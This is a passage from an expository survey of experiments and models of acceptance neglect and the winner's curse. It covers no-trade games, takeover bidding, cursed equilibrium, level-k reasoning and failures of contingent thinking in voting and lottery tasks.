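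Acceptance neglect cannot explain those bets. A person who ignores what the other's agreement reveals would still accept only bets that look good on average, and these didn't. People accepted them for some other reason, perhaps boredom, the pleasure of gambling or a misunderstanding of the payoffs, and the same reason presumably applied in the zero-sum games. The overall rate of betting in a zero-sum game is therefore a poor measure of how many people commit acceptance neglect. Differences between types are more informative, because boredom gives a player no reason to bet more often after learning "B or C" than after learning "A or B". Even so, a player who considered only her own average would also bet more readily at 4 than at 2.

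### Trading when each side has half of the information

Trading games make players' reasoning easier to see because the prices they choose roughly reflect what they think the asset is worth. Carrillo and Palfrey (2007), in *No Trade*, gave a seller an asset that a buyer could try to buy. Each received a private signal, a whole number from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. The asset was worth the average of the two signals in some sessions, the lower signal in others, and the higher signal in the rest. The 86 subjects, students at Princeton, played 20 rounds with a new partner each time, sometimes as buyers and sometimes as sellers.

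This design removes two of the usual explanations for trade. People can't be overconfident about the quality of their own signal, because everybody knows exactly how much each signal counts. Different attitudes to risk can't justify a sale either, because the two signals together determine the value, so no risk remains once the two sides combine their information. In an ordinary market, by contrast, a nervous owner might reasonably sell a risky asset to a bolder buyer.

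Their proof eliminates sellers in turn, starting with the one who has the highest signal. Suppose the asset is worth the average of the two traders' signals, some sellers ask 60, and the highest signal among those sellers is 50. A buyer can gain at that price only if her own signal is above 70, since otherwise the average cannot exceed 60. But if only such buyers accept, the seller with a signal of 50 gives up something worth more than 60 every time he sells, so he should not ask 60. The same argument then applies to the seller with the next-highest signal, and so on until no seller who asks 60 finds a buyer. At each step the seller is certain to lose if he sells, so the argument holds whatever his attitude to risk.

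*No trade* (2011), the published version of the paper, reports that people still traded in between 19% and 35% of cases, depending on the rule for the asset's value and on the trading mechanism. The 2007 working paper reports a slightly lower range. Under the price mechanism, the seller named a price and the buyer accepted or refused it. In the auction, the buyer bid without seeing the seller's price, and they traded at the seller's price if the bid was at least as high.

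| Asset's value | Mechanism | Rounds with trade (2007 figures) | Seller's average result when a trade took place | Seller's average result if every buyer had accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the signals | Price | 31.9% | −4.6 | 13.9 |
| Average of the signals | Auction | 26.7% | −4.2 | 9.8 |
| Lower signal | Price | 24.2% | −5.4 | 15.1 |
| Lower signal | Auction | 16.7% | 7.7 | 19.4 |
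| Higher signal | Price | 30.8% | −7.8 | 12.0 |
| Higher signal | Auction | 21.7% | −12.8 | 8.1 |

The last two columns show how acceptance neglect affects sellers. Their prices would have earned them a healthy profit if buyers had accepted at random. But buyers were more likely to accept when their signals were high, which is when the asset was worth more. As a result, sellers lost money on the trades that took place in five of the six treatments, and buyers gained what the sellers lost.

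By Carrillo and Palfrey's estimates for the first treatment, a seller with a signal of 40 asked about 58 on average. He may have reasoned that the buyer's signal is 50 on average, which makes the asset worth 45 and his profit 13. But buyers typically accepted that price only if their signals were above about 64. Those buyers' signals averaged 82, so the assets they bought were worth about 61, and the seller lost about 3.

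The seller could have protected himself without thinking about the buyer's reasoning. With a signal of 40, the asset could be worth at most 70, so he could not lose by asking 70 or more. In the sessions where the asset was worth the average of the two signals, only 26% of sellers' prices were safe in this way. Where it was worth the lower signal, a seller was safe if he asked for at least his own signal, and 57% of prices were that high. Where it was worth the higher signal, the only safe price was 100, and 8% of sellers asked for it. Carrillo and Palfrey calculate that in the first two cases, the lowest safe price would have made a profit given how buyers actually behaved.

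Buyers did better partly because their task was easier. For instance, when the asset was worth the higher signal, a buyer could guarantee a profit by paying less than her own signal, as buyers did in 73% of purchases under the price mechanism. Buyers were not necessarily better at drawing inferences from the seller's willingness to trade, since the same people made money as buyers and lost it as sellers.

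### Could something else explain these trades?

Confusion about the rules probably doesn't explain most of this trade. The subjects had to pass a quiz before they could start, and they responded sensibly to the parts of the problem that concerned them directly. Sellers raised their prices by about 0.4 to 0.6 points for each additional point of their own signal. Average prices and bids were lowest when the asset was worth the lower signal and highest when it was worth the higher one. But subjects did not account for the link between the other side's signal and the other side's decision.

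Some people may have traded because they found it boring not to. The no-trade proof covers any attitude to risk, but it assumes that people care only about money. The rounds in which the seller's signal was higher than the buyer's provide a rough check, because even people who looked only at their own signals would have had almost no reason to trade. People traded in 3% to 15% of those rounds, compared with 32% to 58% of the rounds in which the buyer's signal was higher. Carelessness and a taste for trading therefore probably account for a modest part of the total. They may have led to more trades when the buyer's signal was higher, since a buyer who wants to trade for fun is more likely to find the price tolerable when her signal is high.

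The difference between the mechanisms is more puzzling. A buyer faces the same decision in both, because her bid in the auction affects whether she trades but not what she pays. Yet trade was less common in the auction under all three rules, mainly because buyers with high signals were more cautious when they could not see the price. This can't simply be because they had less information to draw inferences from, since buyers who used the seller's price as evidence of his signal should have been warier when they could see it, at least if it was low. Perhaps people who are asked for a bid think they will have to pay it, and shade it out of habit. Carrillo and Palfrey leave the question open.

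Subjects showed little sign of learning. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the share of rounds with trade fell in four treatments and rose in two. Subjects saw their partner's signal after every round, but each was a seller only about half the time. In the first treatment, sellers lost an average of 1.5 per round, with a standard deviation of 8.4. Over ten rounds as a seller, the average loss would be 15 with a standard deviation of about 27, so many subjects would have made money as sellers even though sellers lost on average. Subjects also gained about as much on average as buyers as they lost as sellers, so their total earnings gave them no reason to think anything was wrong.

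### Markets with and without gains from trade

People did learn to trade less in the markets that Angrisani and colleagues ran without a commission. The asset was worth the sum of two clues plus a random amount that neither trader could know. Before trading, the subjects spent time learning how the clues related to the value. Each trader then received one clue and set a buying price and a selling price. If one trader's buying price was higher than the other's selling price, they traded halfway between the two.

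The gap between a person's buying and selling prices directly measures her caution. Someone who understands the no-trade argument can set a very low buying price and a very high selling price, so that she trades only on terms that protect her. Over the 30 rounds, subjects widened the gap in response to both their recent losses and their total losses so far. They reacted more strongly to losses in the markets without a commission, where losses were also more frequent.

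Losses can reduce trade even though the average trader in these markets neither gains nor loses. Every trade without a commission has a winner and a loser. The winner has no reason to stop, but a trade needs both sides. If losers become more cautious and winners do not become correspondingly bolder, the number of trades will keep falling, as the no-trade theorem predicts, even if nobody has reasoned the way the theorem describes.

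The evidence on prices fits this account. Angrisani and colleagues calculated what a hypothetical trader with private information could have earned by trading with their subjects in the commission-free markets. These profits were small and shrank over time, mainly because fewer people were willing to trade. The prices at which people did trade reflected only slightly more of the private information at the end than at the beginning. So people had learned to avoid trading, but those who still traded had learned little about inferring what the other side knew.

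Trade declined more slowly when the clues were noisier. The published version of the study (2011) reports that trade came closer to disappearing when the clues were more informative about the asset's value and chance played a smaller part. One likely reason is that people learn less from a loss when it is often just bad luck, as experiments on the takeover problem also suggest. Another is that there is less to learn. If chance determines most of the asset's value, the other trader's clue matters less, so traders lose little by ignoring it.

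Enjoyment could account for some of the remaining trade, and the control sessions with public information were included to measure this. Growing boredom with the experiment cannot explain the decline, because it would also have reduced trade in the markets with a commission.

Neither comparison rules out confusion. A subject who needs ten rounds to understand the market will then trade less where trading is pointless and keep trading where it is profitable, which is the pattern Angrisani and colleagues observed. Showing some subjects the other trader's clue, as Magnani and Oprea did in their swapping game, would help distinguish confusion from acceptance neglect.

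## Which models of the mistake fit the bids?

Bids are better evidence of acceptance neglect than the amount of trade, because a model of the mistake predicts how much a buyer will offer, and in some problems it predicts that she will offer too little. Economists have proposed several models, all of which assume that people overlook what acceptance reveals. The models differ mainly in what they assume people believe about one another.

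### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin assume that each player knows how often the others take each action, but underestimates how closely those actions follow the others' information. They measure this mistake, which they call cursedness, by χ, the probability from 0 to 1 that a player mistakenly gives to the others behaving in the same average way whatever they know. A player with a χ of 0 meets the Bayesian benchmark, while one with a χ of 1 is "fully cursed" and infers nothing from what others do.

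In the 70% example, a buyer with a good signal values the asset at 70 before she thinks about the seller, and at 50 once she takes full account of his agreement to sell. A buyer with cursedness χ values it at (1 − χ) × 50 + χ × 70, or 50 + 20χ. She will pay 60 if χ is above one half.

Because a cursed trader is right about how often others take each action, her mistake does her no harm when the other side's information doesn't affect what the deal is worth to her, or when others act the same way whatever they know, since their actions then reveal nothing. Eyster and Rabin use the second case to show that two cursed traders can never have common knowledge that they will trade. If they did, both would be accepting regardless of their information, so ignoring what acceptance reveals would be harmless and the no-trade result would apply. Traders with different priors, by contrast, can have common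 knowledge that they will trade.

### The best bid for a cursed buyer

In one takeover problem, the company's value to its owner, v, is equally likely to be anything from X to X + R. The company is worth 1.5v to the buyer, and the owner accepts any bid b that is at least v. A bid within the range succeeds with probability (b − X)/R.

The companies whose owners accept are worth (X + b)/2 on average to those owners, and 0.75(X + b) to the buyer. All the companies together, including those she cannot get, would be worth 1.5(X + R/2) to her on average. A buyer with cursedness χ mixes the two figures, so she thinks that her expected profit is

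(b − X)/R × [(1 − χ) × 0.75(X + b) + χ × 1.5(X + R/2) − b]

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the bid that looks best to her:

b = (X + 1.5χ(X + R/2)) / (2 − 1.5(1 − χ))

If the formula gives a number above X + R, she bids X + R, because every owner accepts that bid and she has no reason to pay more.

The formula is easier to understand as a weighted average of 2X, the best bid for a buyer who makes no mistake, and X + R/2, the company's average value to its owner. The weights are 0.5 and 1.5χ respectively, so neglect moves the bid towards the average value. A fully cursed buyer bids three-quarters of the way from 2X to the average value, which is too much if the average is above 2X and too little if it is below.

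### Three designs that separate neglect from overbidding

Holt and Sherman (1994), in *The Loser's Curse*, chose values of X and R that make neglect raise bids, lower them, or leave them unchanged. A computer played the seller, using a rule the buyers knew. The table gives the bids Eyster and Rabin report from the experiment, with the original takeover problem in the last row for comparison.

| Company's value to its owner | Average value to its owner | Best bid | Fully cursed bid | What people bid |
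|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 (X = 1.50, R = 4.50) | 3.75 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 on average |
| 0.50 to 1.00 (X = 0.50, R = 0.50) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 on average |
| 1.00 to 3.00 (X = 1.00, R = 2.00) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 on average |
| 0 to 100 (the original problem) | 50 | 0 | 37.5 | Mostly 50 to 75 |

The second row is the most informative. Someone who bids too much because she enjoys winning, or because she dislikes leaving the laboratory without buying anything, should bid too much in all three designs. But in the second row, people bid 0.74 when the best bid was 1.00. They gave up profitable purchases, as a buyer would if she failed to see that a higher bid also gets her better companies.

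Differences in the stakes cannot explain the pattern either. The best bid earns 12.5 cents a round on average in each design, and the fully cursed bid earns 10.7 cents in both designs where it is a mistake. But the mistake costs less than 2 cents a round, so the subjects had little reason to look hard for a better bid.

### Why neglect alone is not enough

The average bids differ from the best bids in the direction that neglect predicts, but by more than full cursedness would produce. People bid 0.22 more than a fully cursed buyer would in the first design and 0.07 less in the second. Even a χ above 1, which would have no sensible meaning, could not produce these bids, because the formula approaches the average values of 3.75 and 0.75 as χ grows and never passes them.

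The gap is much larger in the original problem, where a fully cursed buyer bids 37.5. According to Eyster and Rabin, the average bid in Ball and colleagues' experiment was 57 at the start and still 55 after 20 rounds of feedback.

Random errors could explain part of the gap, since bids can stray further above 37.5 than below it. But a fully cursed buyer thinks that a bid of 37.5 + d is as good as one of 37.5 − d. If she makes an error less often the more she expects to lose by it, her average bid over the range from 0 to 100 cannot exceed 50, so such errors cannot by themselves produce an average of 55. Random errors are harder to rule out in Holt and Sherman's experiment. People who chose at random from the range of possible values there would have bid 3.75, 0.75 and 2.00 on average, and the average bids alone do not exclude that explanation.

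A model could also include a "joy of winning", an extra benefit that people get from buying the company whatever it turns out to be worth. *Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) lists Holt and Sherman among the researchers who have used it to explain overbidding. It would improve the fit in the original problem and the first design but worsen it in the second, because it should push bids above 0.81 and people bid less than that.

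The bids best fit Samuelson and Bazerman's idea that buyers act as though the seller knew no more than they do, and so offer slightly more than the average value. This predicts bids of just over 3.75, 0.75, 2.00 and 50 in the four problems. The first three are within 0.03 of what people bid. In the original problem, a buyer who offered somewhat more than 50, to be safe or to be fair, would be in the range where most people bid.

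A buyer of this kind thinks that no owner will sell for 45 and that every owner will sell for 55, whereas a cursed buyer understands that a few more owners will sell for each extra dollar she offers.

There are two reasons for caution. In all four problems the average value is also the middle of the range, so a buyer who picked a number near the middle would bid the same. Eyster and Rabin raise this possibility for one of the auction experiments they analyse. An experiment with a lopsided distribution of values, whose average is well away from the middle, could distinguish the two explanations. The idea is also hard to apply elsewhere. As Crawford and Iriberri point out, neither side in an auction is clearly less informed, and it makes little sense to suppose that a bidder ignores her own information or thinks all the others share it.

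Cursed equilibrium predicts that a fully cursed buyer would offer 22.5 for the company even if it were worth 10% less to her than to the seller, since she would think it was worth 45 to her on average and that some owners would sell for half that. Eyster and Rabin find this somewhat unlikely and count it as a limitation. They also suspect that people draw better inferences from actions they have seen than from actions they must imagine, a difference the model leaves out. Tan uses a later version, cursed sequential equilibrium, which covers games where players move in turn.

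### How the model does in auctions

Cursedness fits auctions better than takeovers. Eyster and Rabin apply it to an experiment by Avery and Kagel (1997), in which two bidders each know one of two numbers from 1 to 4. The object is worth the sum of the numbers, and the higher bidder pays the lower bid. A bidder whose number is x should bid 2x in the standard equilibrium. A fully cursed bidder instead adds the other number's average, 2.5, to her own. Her bid of x + 2.5 is above the equilibrium bid if x is below 2.5 and below it if x is above 2.5.

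The inexperienced bidders' bids were close to x + 2.95, which has the same slope as fully cursed bidding but a higher intercept. After 25 auctions, their bids were close to 1.31x + 2.02, with a slope about a third of the way from the cursed slope to the rational one. The best-fitting χ fell from 1.48 to 0.63. Overconfidence cannot explain these bids, since each bidder knows her own half for certain.

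The same analysis helps explain Kagel and Levin's finding that experienced bidders who did well in small groups lost money in larger ones. Eyster and Rabin estimated average χ at 0.51, 0.41, 0.64 and 0.54 for auctions with four, five, six and seven bidders. There is no upward trend, so bidders seem to have been about equally cursed across these group sizes. The same neglect loses them more money in a larger group, because winning there is worse news about the item's value. The model fails with only three bidders, because people bid more than even a fully cursed bidder would.

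In all the experiments that Eyster and Rabin analyse, except for one condition of one experiment, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fits better than a χ of 0, the Bayesian benchmark. This is good evidence that people underuse what others' behaviour reveals. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the cursed equilibrium model, because other models of the same mistake would also beat the Bayesian benchmark.

### Level-k reasoning

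A level-k model drops the assumption that people know how others behave. A level-0 player does something simple, such as choosing at random, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to players one level below. Players above level 0 draw correct inferences, but from an oversimplified view of how others behave.

A level-1 bidder who thinks that her rivals bid at random sees no connection between their bids and their information, so she learns nothing from winning. In Avery and Kagel's auction she bids x + 2.5, exactly like a fully cursed bidder. The two models can make different predictions when each bidder already knows what the object is worth to her. Cursed equilibrium then makes the same prediction as ordinary equilibrium, because what the others know is irrelevant. A level-1 bidder still overbids in some of these auctions because she is wrong about how the others will bid,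 and many experiments have found overbidding there.

Crawford and Iriberri compared the models on inexperienced bidders in three sets of common-value auctions. Level-k fitted better in two of them, and cursed equilibrium had a modest advantage in the third. They also analysed a set of auctions where bidders knew their own values. In three of the four data sets, they estimated that 59% to 65% of bidders were at level 1 with a random level 0, but in the other the estimate was only 21%. They suspect that many bidders in that experiment misunderstood how a high bid could hurt them when the winner pays only the second-highest bid, which the level-k model does not allow for.

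In the takeover problem, the level-1 buyer's bid depends heavily on the choice of level 0. Suppose a level-0 seller sets a random minimum price between 0 and 100, whatever his company is worth. The level-1 buyer then thinks that a bid of b succeeds with probability b/100 and brings her a company worth 75, so she bids 37.5, like a fully cursed buyer. If the level-0 seller instead accepts half of all offers, regardless of size, she offers as little as she can. Assuming a level-0 seller who accepts anything above the company's average value to him would produce bids just above 50, but that only restates Samuelson and Bazerman's idea.

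Including level-2 buyers worsens the fit. A level-1 seller accepts any offer that covers the company's value to him. A level-2 buyer expects this, correctly infers what his acceptance means, and bids zero. So any mixture of level-1 and level-2 buyers that starts from the random-price seller bids less than a fully cursed buyer, whose bid is already below the observed bids.

### Analogy-based expectations

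Philippe Jehiel proposed analogy-based expectations, and he and Frédéric Koessler (2008) applied them to games with private information. In their account, a player sorts the other players' possible situations into classes and learns only how those players behave on average within each class. Eyster and Rabin note that a player who puts every situation into one class is fully cursed.

Finer classes give different predictions. Suppose a takeover buyer sorts companies into those worth less than 50 to their owners and those worth more. She realises that a bid of 20 will attract only companies from the lower half, whose average value to her is 37.5, but she overlooks the differences within that half. She therefore bids 18.75, half as much as a fully cursed buyer. Partial cursedness can produce the same bid (with a χ of 0.2), but a partially cursed buyer slightly underweights everything the seller's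 acceptance reveals, while the buyer with two classes learns from it only which half the company is in.

This is a reasonable description of someone who knows a market in broad outline. But the modeller has to choose the classes, which Eyster and Rabin see as a practical disadvantage compared with a single number that applies to every game. Finer classes also don't explain the takeover bids, because this division moves the prediction further below 50.

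### Cursed rationalizability

Cohen and Li keep the failure of inference but drop the assumption that people know how often others take each action. In their model, cursed rationalizability, a player may hold any belief about the others' behaviour consistent with those others' incentives. A bidder correctly works out that an informed seller will accept low bids only for bad companies, but does not use this when she estimates what the company is worth to her. The model rules out an action only if no such belief would make it look best to her.

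A small game shows how cursedness differs from level-k. A project is good with probability 3/4 and bad otherwise. Player 1 knows which it is and takes part only if it is good. Player 2 must decide whether to enter without knowing. If she enters, she gains 1 when player 1 takes part. When player 1 stays away, she loses 1 on a good project and 5 on a bad one. Since player 1 stays away only from bad projects, her expected profit from entering is 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 5 = −1/2, and she should stay out. A fully cursed player 2 also expects player 1 to stay away a quarter of the time, but thinks the project would then still be good with probability 3/4, so she expects a loss of 2 instead of 5. She calculates her expected profit as 3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4 and enters.

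A level-1 player might enter too, depending on what level 0 does. A level-2 player never enters, because she expects player 1 to follow his own interest and draws the right conclusion from his absence. A cursed player enters no matter how many steps she reasons through, because she makes the same mistake at each one.

The difference from cursed equilibrium is narrower. Cohen and Li construct a game in which one player sees how a coin has landed and the other doesn't, and each can call heads or tails or take a sure payment. Cursed equilibrium predicts that both take the payment. If players can be wrong about each other, some calls are still possible for any χ of at least one half, because the player who sees the coin can hold one belief about what the other will do after seeing heads and a conflicting one after seeing tails.

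In the experiments on takeovers and auctions, the two models make practically the same predictions, so the data cannot distinguish between them. Holt and Sherman's subjects bid in whole cents, which creates ties, so cursed rationalizability predicts a short range of bids in each case. The average bids of 3.78 and 0.74 fall just outside the predicted ranges of 3.42 to 3.70 and 0.76 to 0.86, again farther from the best bid than predicted. Dropping the assumption of correct beliefs makes the model more plausible for people who face a problem for the first time, but its predictions still miss the average bids.

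### How the models do on betting data

Søvik's four-state betting game is a good test because the types who should refuse the bet need different amounts of reasoning to see that they should. The table below shows what two of the models predict in the first version of the game, where a player whose offer to bet is refused still gets 1. The level-k column assumes that level-0 players accept at random. The other column gives the values of χ at which cursed rationalizability leaves betting as the only option, with a small refinement by Cohen and Li under which players initially give every action of the other side some chance.

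| What the player learns | Levels that gain by betting, given their beliefs | χ at which the player must bet |
|---|---|---|
| A or B (player 1) | 1 | 29/30 or more |
| B or C (player 2) | 1 and 2 | 7/8 or more |
| C or D (player 1) | 1 to 3 | 7/8 or more |
| D (player 2) | 1 to 4 | Any |

Both models can therefore explain why the "A or B" type bet least often and the "D" type most often, if people differ in their level or their cursedness. Crawford and Iriberri report that Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) explained betting in this kind of game with a close relative of level-k. The models can be tested against each other because level-k implies that the "C or D" type bets more often than the "B or C" type, whereas cursed rationalizability has the same threshold for both.

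Analogy classes can produce a similar pattern. Suppose player 1 treats a player 2 who knows the state is A as a separate case, because that type obviously refuses, and groups the other two types together. Player 1 will then refuse after learning "A or B" but bet after learning "C or D". If player 2 groups both types of player 1 together, he bets after learning "B or C".

When χ is below 7/8, even when it is zero, cursed rationalizability allows all three types who should refuse the bet to either accept or refuse it, because accepting is harmless if the other side is sure to refuse. Cohen and Li calculate that only highly cursed players would bet in Søvik's second version, where a refused offer costs something. The drop in betting between the two versions fits a population in which some people are highly cursed and many are not.

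### Would experienced players not notice?

Cursed equilibrium assumes that a player knows how often others bid each amount. She would need experience to know this, and with that much experience she should also have noticed that she keeps losing money. The economist Drew Fudenberg made a related criticism in 2006. He argued that cursedness is real but usually declines with experience, so it does not belong in an equilibrium, which is meant to describe behaviour that has settled down.

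Eyster and Rabin anticipated the problem and suggest that each new generation of bidders might see the bids from earlier auctions, but not what the earlier bidders knew or what the objects turned out to be worth. Such bidders could learn exactly how others bid without learning that winning suggests the object is worth less than they estimated.

Cohen and Li reply that this defence works only for experienced players, while neglect is most useful as an explanation where nobody has much experience. Examples are one-off events such as the sale of a company, a government auction of a stretch of seabed, or a litigant's choice between settling and going to trial. They conclude that economists should separate the mistake from the assumption of equilibrium, so that doubts about one do not count against the other.

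This is convincing for one-off decisions, and it does little to weaken the theory in the takeover problem, where a buyer can work out how often sellers will accept from the instructions alone. It does not explain why people keep overbidding over 20 rounds when they see the company's value and their own profit after each one. Eyster and Rabin's defence does not cover those buyers either, because they see all the information it assumes people lack. The better explanation for their overbidding is that the results of single rounds are too noisy to learn from.

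Crawford and Iriberri doubt that experience could leave people with an intermediate χ, because someone who has realised that there is a connection to look for has no obvious reason to account for only part of it. Their estimates for inexperienced bidders mostly fit this, clustering near 0 and 1. But six of the 14 experienced bidders in Avery and Kagel's auctions had estimates between 0.4 and 0.8, so some people do seem to account for only part of the connection.

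## Is the mistake about other people or about reasoning through cases?

Cursed equilibrium, read literally, and level-k reasoning both attribute the mistake to a player's beliefs about other people. The rival account is that a buyer overpays because she has trouble with contingent reasoning, working out what would be true in each possible case, including the case in which her choice matters. In a survey of the experiments, Niederle and Vespa call this the failure of contingent thinking. If this account is right, she should make the same mistake when there is no seller.

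### Replacing the seller with a card

Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, replaced the seller in the takeover problem with a set of cards. A participant saw 100 cards with the values 0 to 99, which the computer then turned face down and shuffled. She named a bid and picked a card. If her bid was at least as high as the card's value, she paid the bid and received 150% of that value. Otherwise nothing happened. An informed seller would follow the same rule, so the best bid was still zero. But the instructions mentioned no seller, so she could not misjudge a seller's knowledge or motives.

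The 277 people who played this version still overbid. Among those who began with this version and had short instructions, only 7.5% of bids were zero. People who had first played a simpler version and whose instructions included more worked examples did best, but even they bid zero only 40% of the time. Average bids ranged from 29 to 39 across the groups, close to the 37.5 that a fully cursed buyer would offer. The averages are this close partly because they include the zero bids, without which they would be roughly 41 to 49.

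Charness and Levin allowed for boredom, as Casari and colleagues did, by also running a version with values from 20 to 119, where the best bid is 40 and earns a small profit. About 2% of bids were 40, and 83% to 88% were higher. The longer instructions did not help in this version.

This version also supports the suspicion that rounds without a purchase push bids up. After such a round, people raised their next bid 46% of the time and lowered it 19% of the time. After a profitable purchase, they raised it 16% of the time and lowered it 43% of the time.

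The average bids are lower than the 50 to 75 that is typical in experiments with a seller, so removing the seller may have helped a little. But the experiments differed in their participants, payments and instructions, and Charness and Levin did not run a group that faced a seller. In Grosskopf and colleagues' experiment, a human seller did not help.

Eyster and Rabin allowed for a looser reading of their model, in which a player holds no false belief about anyone but doesn't look for the connection between a bid's success and the value of what it buys. Charness and Levin accept that their results are compatible with this reading, but their card experiment shows that the mistake doesn't require another person.

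### From bids to lotteries

Charness and Levin then used a much simpler version of the problem, in which half of the cards were worth 0 and the other half 99. A bid of 50 now buys the same cards as a bid of 0 and costs more, so the only sensible bids are 0 and 99. The table shows the results of four possible bids, and how many of 46 new participants chose each one when Charness and Levin described the results as lotteries, without mentioning cards or bidding.

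| Bid | Result if the card is worth 0 | Result if the card is worth 99 | Average result | People who chose it as a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| 33 | −33 | 0 | −16.50 | 3 |
| 66 | −66 | 0 | −33 | 0 |
| 99 | −99 | +49.50 | −24.75 | 4 |

Most bidders solved only part of the problem. Between 83% and 91% of bids, depending on the instructions, were 0, 99 or 100, and the pointless bids in between became rarer with practice. But only 30% to 59% of bids, depending on the group, were zero, the best bid. Most of the others were at or near 99, which loses about 25 on average. Some of these bidders would have lost less in the harder problem with 100 possible values, where a naive bid of 68 loses only about 12.

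The high bids in this version are not acceptance neglect in the strict sense, because a bid of 99 buys every card, so the buyer learns nothing about a card's value from getting it. A fully cursed buyer would think the card is worth 74.25 to her on average and refuse to pay 99 for it. People who bid 99 must have made some broader mistake, perhaps picturing the good card and the profit on it without giving the worthless card equal weight.

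When people chose among lotteries that showed the results of each bid, 85% chose the equivalent of a zero bid. In a second set of lotteries, based on cards worth 20 or 119, 30 of 40 people (75%) chose the best option, while 49% to 58% of bids in the corresponding card game were the best ones. The lotteries offered the same risks as the card games, so a liking for risk can't explain most of the high bids.

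Removing the seller did not stop the overbidding. Reducing the number of possible values removed most of the pointless bids, and listing the consequences removed most of the rest. About 20% of people still chose badly among the lotteries. Charness and Levin suggest that some of them enjoyed gambling with money the experimenters had just given them, and treat 80% choosing well as roughly the most that any presentation of the problem can achieve.

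### One uncertain firm or two certain ones

With the lotteries, people no longer have to list the cases, calculate the result in each one, or keep in mind that only one will happen. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, separated the last of these tasks from the other two.

In their uncertain version, a single firm is worth either 20 or 120, with equal probability. It sells at any price at or above its value, and the buyer receives 1.5 times that value. In the certain version, there are two firms, one worth 20 and the other 120, and the buyer names one price that applies to both. The experimenters doubled the payoffs in the uncertain version to make the two comparable.

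| Price | Firm worth 20 | Firm worth 120 | Two certain firms | One uncertain firm, payoffs doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Gains 10 | Doesn't sell | Gains 10 | Gains 20 or 0, which averages 10 |
| 120 | Loses 90 | Gains 60 | Loses 30 | Loses 180 or gains 120, which averages a loss of 30 |

The arithmetic is the same in both versions. A buyer who offers 120 gains 60 on the good firm and loses 90 on the bad one, for a net loss. The only difference is that she gets both results in the certain version and one or the other in the uncertain version.

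Each of the 371 online workers saw one version for 20 rounds, with different pairs of values and no feedback. Five more rounds used values so close together that the higher price was better. With firms worth 50 and 54, for example, a price of 54 gains 21 on the first and 27 on the second, while a price of 50 gains only 25 in total. These rounds identified people who were just following a rule of always offering the lower value.

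Martínez-Marquina and colleagues counted people as successful if they offered the better price in the last five of the 20 rounds and in all five extra rounds. The success rate was 19.7% with one uncertain firm and 41.5% with two certain firms. Risk preferences don't explain the difference. About 70% of participants in both versions never chose the riskier option in a later set of lotteries, and the gap remained when the researchers controlled for those choices. The gap also appeared in the five extra rounds, where the higher price is better whatever one's attitude to risk.

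When people were given a single firm whose value they knew, only 62.6% consistently offered exactly that value over the last ten rounds. The share who consistently made the best offer was 42.9 percentage points lower when the single firm's value was uncertain. Uncertainty accounts for 21.8 of those points, about half, and the rest comes from having to deal with two values instead of one.

That split depends on the measure. In a second sample, among people who had already mastered the single known firm, uncertainty accounted for 40% of the difficulty. In the first sample, it accounted for about 70% of the median participant's difficulty, measured by lost earnings. The gap also looks smaller when counting prices instead of people. According to the online appendices by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues, 54% of prices in the certain version equaled the lower value, compared with 43% in the uncertain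 one. Certainty seems to help people behave consistently as well as find the right price.

The advice participants wrote for a future player hints at why. For the firms worth 20 and 120, 53% of participants in the certain version mentioned all four combinations of price and value, compared with 27% in the uncertain version. After the researchers accounted for this, the difference in success shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. But people who had solved the problem would naturally write more complete advice, so this does not prove that listing the combinations led them to the answer.

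### Votes that people see and votes they imagine

Nobody acts on private information in either of these experiments. Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, reintroduced informed players but made their behaviour completely predictable. The description and main figures here come from the 2012 working-paper version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*.

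A jar contains ten balls, some red and some blue, and a computer draws one at random. The participant knows how many balls of each colour there are but doesn't see the one drawn. Two computerised voters see it. If the ball is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each independently votes blue with a probability that the participant knows. She then votes, and she wins $2 if the majority vote matches the ball's colour. With seven red balls and a probability of one half, the possibilities are as follows.

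| Ball | Computers' votes | Chance | If she votes red | If she votes blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Both red | 70% | $2 | $2 |
| Blue | Both red | 7.5% | $0 | $0 |
| Blue | One of each | 15% | $0 | $2 |
| Blue | Both blue | 7.5% | $2 | $2 |

Her vote matters only when the computers disagree, and they disagree only when the ball is blue. She should therefore vote blue, even though the ball is probably red. Voting blue wins 92.5% of the time, while voting red wins 77.5% of the time. She can see that blue is better without calculating any probabilities. She also knows exactly how the computers vote, so a mistake can't come from a false belief about them.

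In this version, 79% of participants still failed to vote correctly after many rounds without feedback. With detailed feedback after each round, 50% failed. Esponda and Vespa then gave new participants the same problem but showed them the computers' votes before they voted, and only 22% failed. Those who succeeded went on to play the original version, without seeing the computers' votes first, and 79% of them failed.

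These participants could draw the right inference from a split vote they had seen, but most could not draw it from one that had not happened yet. To vote correctly in advance, a participant has to think of the different ways the computers might vote, notice that her own vote matters only if they split, suppose that they have split, and work out what that would mean. When she sees one red vote and one blue vote on the screen, she only has to do the last step.

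Imagining a piece of information may also change people's beliefs less than receiving it. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023) split contingent thinking into two parts: updating on information one has not yet received, and comparing several possible pieces of information at the same time. In a later version of the paper, Aina and colleagues conclude that people treat hypothetical signals as less informative than real ones. A buyer might therefore understand that the seller's agreement would be bad news, but still adjust her estimate less than she would if she heard him agree.

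Two further results suggest that the trouble goes beyond reading other people's private information. In one experiment, Esponda and Vespa changed the rules so that the computers knew nothing about the ball and their votes gave no clue to its colour. The participant won if at least one of the three votes matched the ball's colour, and at least one computer always voted red. Voting blue was therefore certain to win, but 65% of participants failed to see it. They just had to notice that their own vote could affect the result only if the ball was blue.

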